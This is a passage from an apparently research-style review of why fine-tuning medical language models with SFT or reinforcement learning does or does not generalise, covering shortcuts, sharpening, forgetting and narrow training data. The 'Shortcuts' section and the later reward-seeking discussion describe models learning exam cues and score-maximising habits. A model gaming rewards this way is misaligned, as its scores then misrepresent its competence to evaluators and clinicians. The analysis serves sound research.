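Exam questions allow a different test, because some require only a fact while others require several steps of reasoning. Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds in *Reasoning or Knowledge*, the published version of their BioMed-R1 paper. They trained a small language model, PubMedBERT, to predict the reasoning and knowledge labels that MedXpertQA questions already have, then applied it to the other benchmarks. It agreed with the original labels on 81% of 100 held-out questions, about as often as medically trained annotators did (79%). A rule based on word count reached 72%, so much of the distinction is between long and short questions.

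The classifier labelled 32.8% of the 12,609 questions as reasoning-heavy. This share depends on the mix of benchmarks. MedMCQA supplies a third of the questions, and without it the share would be 45%.

| Benchmark | Reasoning-heavy (%) | DeepSeek-R1, knowledge-heavy (%) | DeepSeek-R1, reasoning-heavy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 65.4 | 93.2 | 88.7 |
| MedMCQA | 8.5 | 79.1 | 79.0 |
| PubMedQA | 4.2 | 76.4 | 90.5 |
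| MMLU-Pro, health and biology | 11.7 | 83.2 | 89.9 |
| MedXpertQA | 68.3 | 37.5 | 35.9 |
| Questions from *NEJM* | 45.4 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| All 11 question sets | 32.8 | 75.3 | 64.3 |

Thapa and colleagues report that models consistently do worse on reasoning-heavy questions than on knowledge-heavy ones. DeepSeek-R1's gap is 11 points, but most of it arises because the two groups of questions contain different mixes of benchmarks. MedXpertQA, the hardest benchmark in the table, supplies 40% of the reasoning-heavy questions and only 9% of the knowledge-heavy ones. If the knowledge-heavy questions had the same mix of benchmarks as the reasoning-heavy ones, the gap would shrink to about 1.5 points for R1, and from 8.1 points to about 0.4 for OpenAI's o4-mini. The overall gap is therefore poor evidence that these two models are worse at reasoning than at recall.

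Comparing scores on the same questions before and after training avoids this problem. If reinforcement learning improves reasoning but can't add facts, it should help more with reasoning-heavy questions than with questions that mainly test recall.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Knowledge-heavy (%) | Reasoning-heavy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, direct prompt | 48.4 | 36.0 |
| None, step-by-step prompt | 56.9 | 40.7 |
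| SFT on m23k with R1's reasoning | 60.5 | 47.1 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on 7,627 hard questions | 63.6 | 49.0 |
| SFT on m23k and the hard questions | 60.5 | 49.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on m23k and the hard questions | 59.5 | 43.6 |

The prediction does not hold here. After SFT, reinforcement learning added 3.1 points on knowledge-heavy questions and 1.9 on reasoning-heavy ones, although the extra questions were chosen for reasoning. The 1.2-point difference is within the margin of about ±1.9 points given by the earlier rule of thumb, so the two gains may well be equal.

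A step-by-step prompt raised the knowledge-heavy score by 8.5 points without supplying any medical facts, so the model must already have had many of the facts and failed to use them. Thapa and colleagues think that reinforcement learning discourages irrelevant or inaccurate lines of reasoning, which would help with recall too.

The last two rows compare the methods on the same questions. SFT on R1's reasoning was 5.5 points ahead on reasoning-heavy questions but only 1 point ahead on knowledge-heavy ones. If R1 had mainly contributed facts, one would expect a larger lead on the knowledge-heavy questions, although long patient cases also require facts.

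Missing knowledge is therefore a good explanation of why reinforcement learning fails on tasks where the model never succeeds. It is a less convincing explanation of why a gain on one medical exam does not carry over to another, unless the second exam covers facts the model never learned.

### Shortcuts

Rewarding a model for choosing the right option also reinforces any habit that tends to select right options. Suppose the longest option is correct in 40% of the training questions. At first, a model picks the longest option without further thought in 20% of its attempts and is right in 30% of the others, so its accuracy is 32%. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the probability of each approach by a factor proportional to its average reward. After one round, the model picks the longest option without further thought in 25% of attempts (0.2 × 0.40 ÷ 0.32). After ten rounds,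 it does so in 82% of attempts, and its accuracy has risen to 38%.

On an out-of-distribution exam where the longest option is correct only 25% of the time, training lowers the model's accuracy from 29% to 26%, assuming its other attempts are still right 30% of the time. The same training raised its accuracy in distribution by 6 points.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes such changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that an attempt either has or lacks,

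change in the trait's share = Cov(ω, s)

where s is 1 for attempts with the trait and 0 for the rest, and ω is the factor by which a training step changes an attempt's probability. In the first round of the example, ω is 1.25 for attempts that pick the longest option and about 0.94 for the others, which gives a covariance of 0.05, the rise from 20% to 25%. The equation does not require the trait to cause the reward. In the paper's experiment with GRPO on school-level mathematics, a feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction in which it moved.

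SFT can teach the same habits as reinforcement learning, because a model trained to imitate answer letters also benefits from any cue that predicts them.

Medical models show several possible signs of shortcuts. Med-RLVR revealed its answer before reasoning, and ChexReason may have learned a labelling convention. The most direct evidence is that two medically trained models gained 5 to 6 points on English questions about an invented organ, where medical facts could not have helped.

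DRG-Sapphire also began to give the billing code before the explanation, although its SFT examples included both orders. Accuracy fell from 38.5% to 35.5% when Wang and colleagues penalised early answers, and to 30.2% when they trained the model to compare three candidate codes first. Predicting the code directly evidently worked better for this task. It would be a harmful shortcut only if it relied on something peculiar to the hospital, such as its doctors' stock phrases, and a test at a second hospital would show whether it did. Four physicians still gave the explanations a median of 4 out of 5 for both accuracy and helpfulness, so a convincing explanation does not prove that the reasoning produced the answer.

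A simple test for exam shortcuts would be to give the base and trained models the answer options without the questions, then compare the gain from training with the gain when the questions are included.

### Sharpening

Reinforcement learning might also add no new abilities and only make the model choose its better answers more often. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a question is correct. If each attempt is right with probability p,

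pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Consider an invented test with two questions.

| | Question A, chance per attempt | Question B, chance per attempt | Accuracy | Average pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 10% | 30% | 78% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training raised accuracy by half, but the model can no longer solve question B. With eight attempts per question, the base model does better.

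Researchers usually estimate pass@k by sampling n attempts, where n is at least k, and counting the c correct ones. The estimate is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one correct attempt. This equals 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this measure central to the debate with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models generally caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. The researchers concluded that RLVR mostly favours lines of reasoning the base model already produces, whereas training on a stronger model's reasoning can add new ones.

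Two papers offer the main replies. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier training runs were too short and too narrow. After much longer training on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles, a small model solved some problems that its base model failed to solve however many attempts it had. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects to the measure, because a base model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. It counts only attempts whose reasoning another model judged sound. On that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model on recent mathematics contests, even with many attempts.

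The second objection is stronger for multiple-choice exams, where guessing alone gives a high pass@k. Billing codes are a much better test, and Wang and colleagues' results fit the sharpening explanation well.

| Share of cases used for SFT | Accuracy before and after GRPO (%) | Majority vote of eight answers before GRPO (%) | Pass@8 before and after GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44.6, 52.8 | 50.9 | 75.3, 64.2 |
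| 75% | 46.5, 53.5 | 52.8 | 76.2, 64.9 |
| 95% | 47.0, 53.5 | 53.3 | 76.9, 67.7 |

In every row, accuracy rises and pass@8 falls by 9 to 11 points, far more than chance would produce on 26,244 test cases. Taking a majority vote over eight answers from the SFT model, with no reinforcement learning, gives 77% to 97% of the gain from GRPO, so reinforcement learning mostly taught the model to give the answer it already favoured. All the models ran at the same low temperature, and a higher setting might recover some of the lost variety in the answers.

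Wang and colleagues point out that a hospital uses only the first answer, so the trade may be worthwhile. Jeddi and colleagues saw falls in pass@16 for medical images, which are less clear evidence of the same trade.

A gain from sharpening could extend beyond the training distribution, because a model that learns to settle on its best answer could do so on every exam. This may be what happened with AlphaMed. If sharpening explains the gains, they should be small on new tests where the base model rarely finds the right answer, and scores should fall where a test needs answers that training has made rarer. Researchers could check this by measuring the base model's pass@k on each out-of-distribution test with free-text answers and seeing whether it predicts the later gain.

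### Forgetting

A model uses the same weights for every task, so training it on exam questions can make it worse at writing summaries or following instructions. Supervised fine-tuning may do more of this damage than reinforcement learning, because it trains the model on text the model did not generate.

Suppose a base model answers a question correctly in its own style half the time, correctly in a teacher's style 1% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Reinforcement learning samples the model's own attempts and favours the correct ones, most of which are in its own style. SFT on the teacher's solutions moves it to a style that it almost never used. One can measure the distance between the trained model f and the base model b with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

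KL(f, b) = sum over outputs y of f(y) × ln(f(y) ÷ b(y))

where f(y) and b(y) are the probabilities that the two models write y.

| Output | Base model | After ideal reinforcement learning | After ideal SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, own style | 50% | 98% | 0% |
| Right, teacher's style | 1% | 2% | 100% |
| Wrong | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| KL divergence from base | 0 | 0.67 | 4.6 |

The SFT and reinforcement learning models are both always right, but the SFT model ends up about seven times as far from its starting point as the reinforcement learning model. If SFT used the model's own correct attempts instead, it would end up in the same place as reinforcement learning. How far the model moves therefore depends more on the source of the examples than on the algorithm.

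In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal measured this distance as KL divergence on the new task. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, as well as a robot-control model. At the same score on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities than models trained with SFT. The KL divergence predicted forgetting for both methods. In a simplified experiment, a model trained with SFT on examples chosen to minimise this divergence forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. Huan and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics, likewise found that SFT changed the model's internal representations and choice of words more than reinforcement learning did.

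Medical studies have recorded the losses but have not measured the distance. The drops in instruction following among the MeditronFO models are consistent with forgetting. Dong and colleagues' image experiment comes closer to testing the mechanism. On questions from a new source, the model performed worse than before training after SFT on reference answers, but not after SFT on its own correct attempts. The explanation predicts this result, although the two sets of examples also differed in form.

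A model trained on its own attempts can still drift from its starting point. To limit this, developers often add a penalty to reinforcement learning that grows with the model's KL divergence from that starting point. When Wang and colleagues removed this penalty from DRG-Sapphire's training, the model frequently collapsed. When they phased it out instead, accuracy was 0.4 to 1.4 points higher than with a constant penalty, but pass@8 was about 4.6 points lower. They did not test the model on other tasks, so any losses there are unknown. AlphaMed's low scores on free-text questions also show that a model trained only with reinforcement learning can do worse than its base model on a related question format.

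To test the explanation properly on medical models, researchers would need to measure the KL divergence at several checkpoints of SFT and reinforcement learning, then check whether it predicts the out-of-distribution gain among checkpoints with equal in-distribution accuracy. The calculation needs only the probabilities that the two models assign to sampled text, so anyone with their weights could do it.

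### Narrow training data

If all training questions have the same form, training does not push a model to learn anything that works more widely. This explanation is closely tied to the title claim of *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), in which Chu and colleagues trained models on a card game and a navigation task.

In the card game, a model has to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the out-of-distribution test, the instructions changed their values to 11, 12 and 13. The navigation task used compass directions in training and left and right in the test. Both methods started from a model that had already been trained with some SFT.

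| Test with new rules, text version | Starting model (%) | More SFT (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Navigation | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |

The SFT models had largely learned to apply the old rules regardless of the instructions. But the paper's results are less one-sided than its title, because Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning failed without the initial SFT. Without it, the model did not follow the required format well enough to earn rewards.

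Later work attributes much of the contrast to the training data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) tested SFT on the same card game and a box-pushing puzzle. Models trained with varied instructions also handled new variants, and written-out reasoning helped them with harder problems. Hou and colleagues' mathematics experiment and the medical experiments with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning also suggest that the data matters, because SFT largely caught up when given more or better examples.

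The shift in Chu and colleagues' games is also unusual because the prompt states the new rule that changes the correct answer, so a model can succeed by reading carefully. A new medical exam rarely comes with such an explanation.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, December 2026) offers a more general account. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

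A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model is trained for 1,000 updates. The odds that it uses a trick that works on only one exam rise by 1% with each update on that exam, while the odds that it uses a general strategy rise by 0.2% with every update.

| Training data | Updates per exam | Growth of each exam's trick | Growth of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exam | 1,000 | about 21,000 times | 7.4 times |
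| Ten exams | 100 | 2.7 times | 7.4 times |

With one exam, the trick easily dominates, but with more than five, the general strategy grows faster than any single trick. *Physics of RL*, which also uses a toy model, finds that a strategy that starts out rarer can still come to dominate if the training is diverse enough.

The strategy that scores best may not be medical reasoning, however. Both works concern reward-seeking, where a model infers what earns a high score and does that. For example, ruling out options that contain "always" might help on all ten exams but be useless for writing a clinical note. By this argument, adding more multiple-choice exams would select for exam technique as well as medical skill, and only a variety of tasks and formats could separate the two.

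Medical evidence on this point is limited. Thapa and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on three sets of 7,627 hard questions, one favouring reasoning, one favouring knowledge and one mixing the two. Overall accuracy was 58.8%, 58.2% and 58.1% respectively, so the type of question made little difference. However, all three sets came from the same exam collections.

They also tested how models recover from a false start, by beginning each reply with a wrong answer and a remark that the model was unsure. This reduced the accuracy of their m23k model from 56.1% to 45.3%. After they added similar false starts to a quarter of the SFT examples, the model scored 53.8% on this test. Its accuracy on ordinary questions rose only from 56.1% to 56.6%, so the added examples helped almost entirely with recovery from false starts.

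Med-U1 had the most varied training of the text models but showed no clear gain over its base model on MMLU-Pro Health, though that comparison is too loose to be strong evidence against the explanation. A better experiment would train three copies of the same base model on 20,000 questions each, drawn from one exam for the first, five exams for the second, and a mix of exams, calculations, conversations and clinical notes for the third. It would then test all three on questions whose source and format did not appear in their training.
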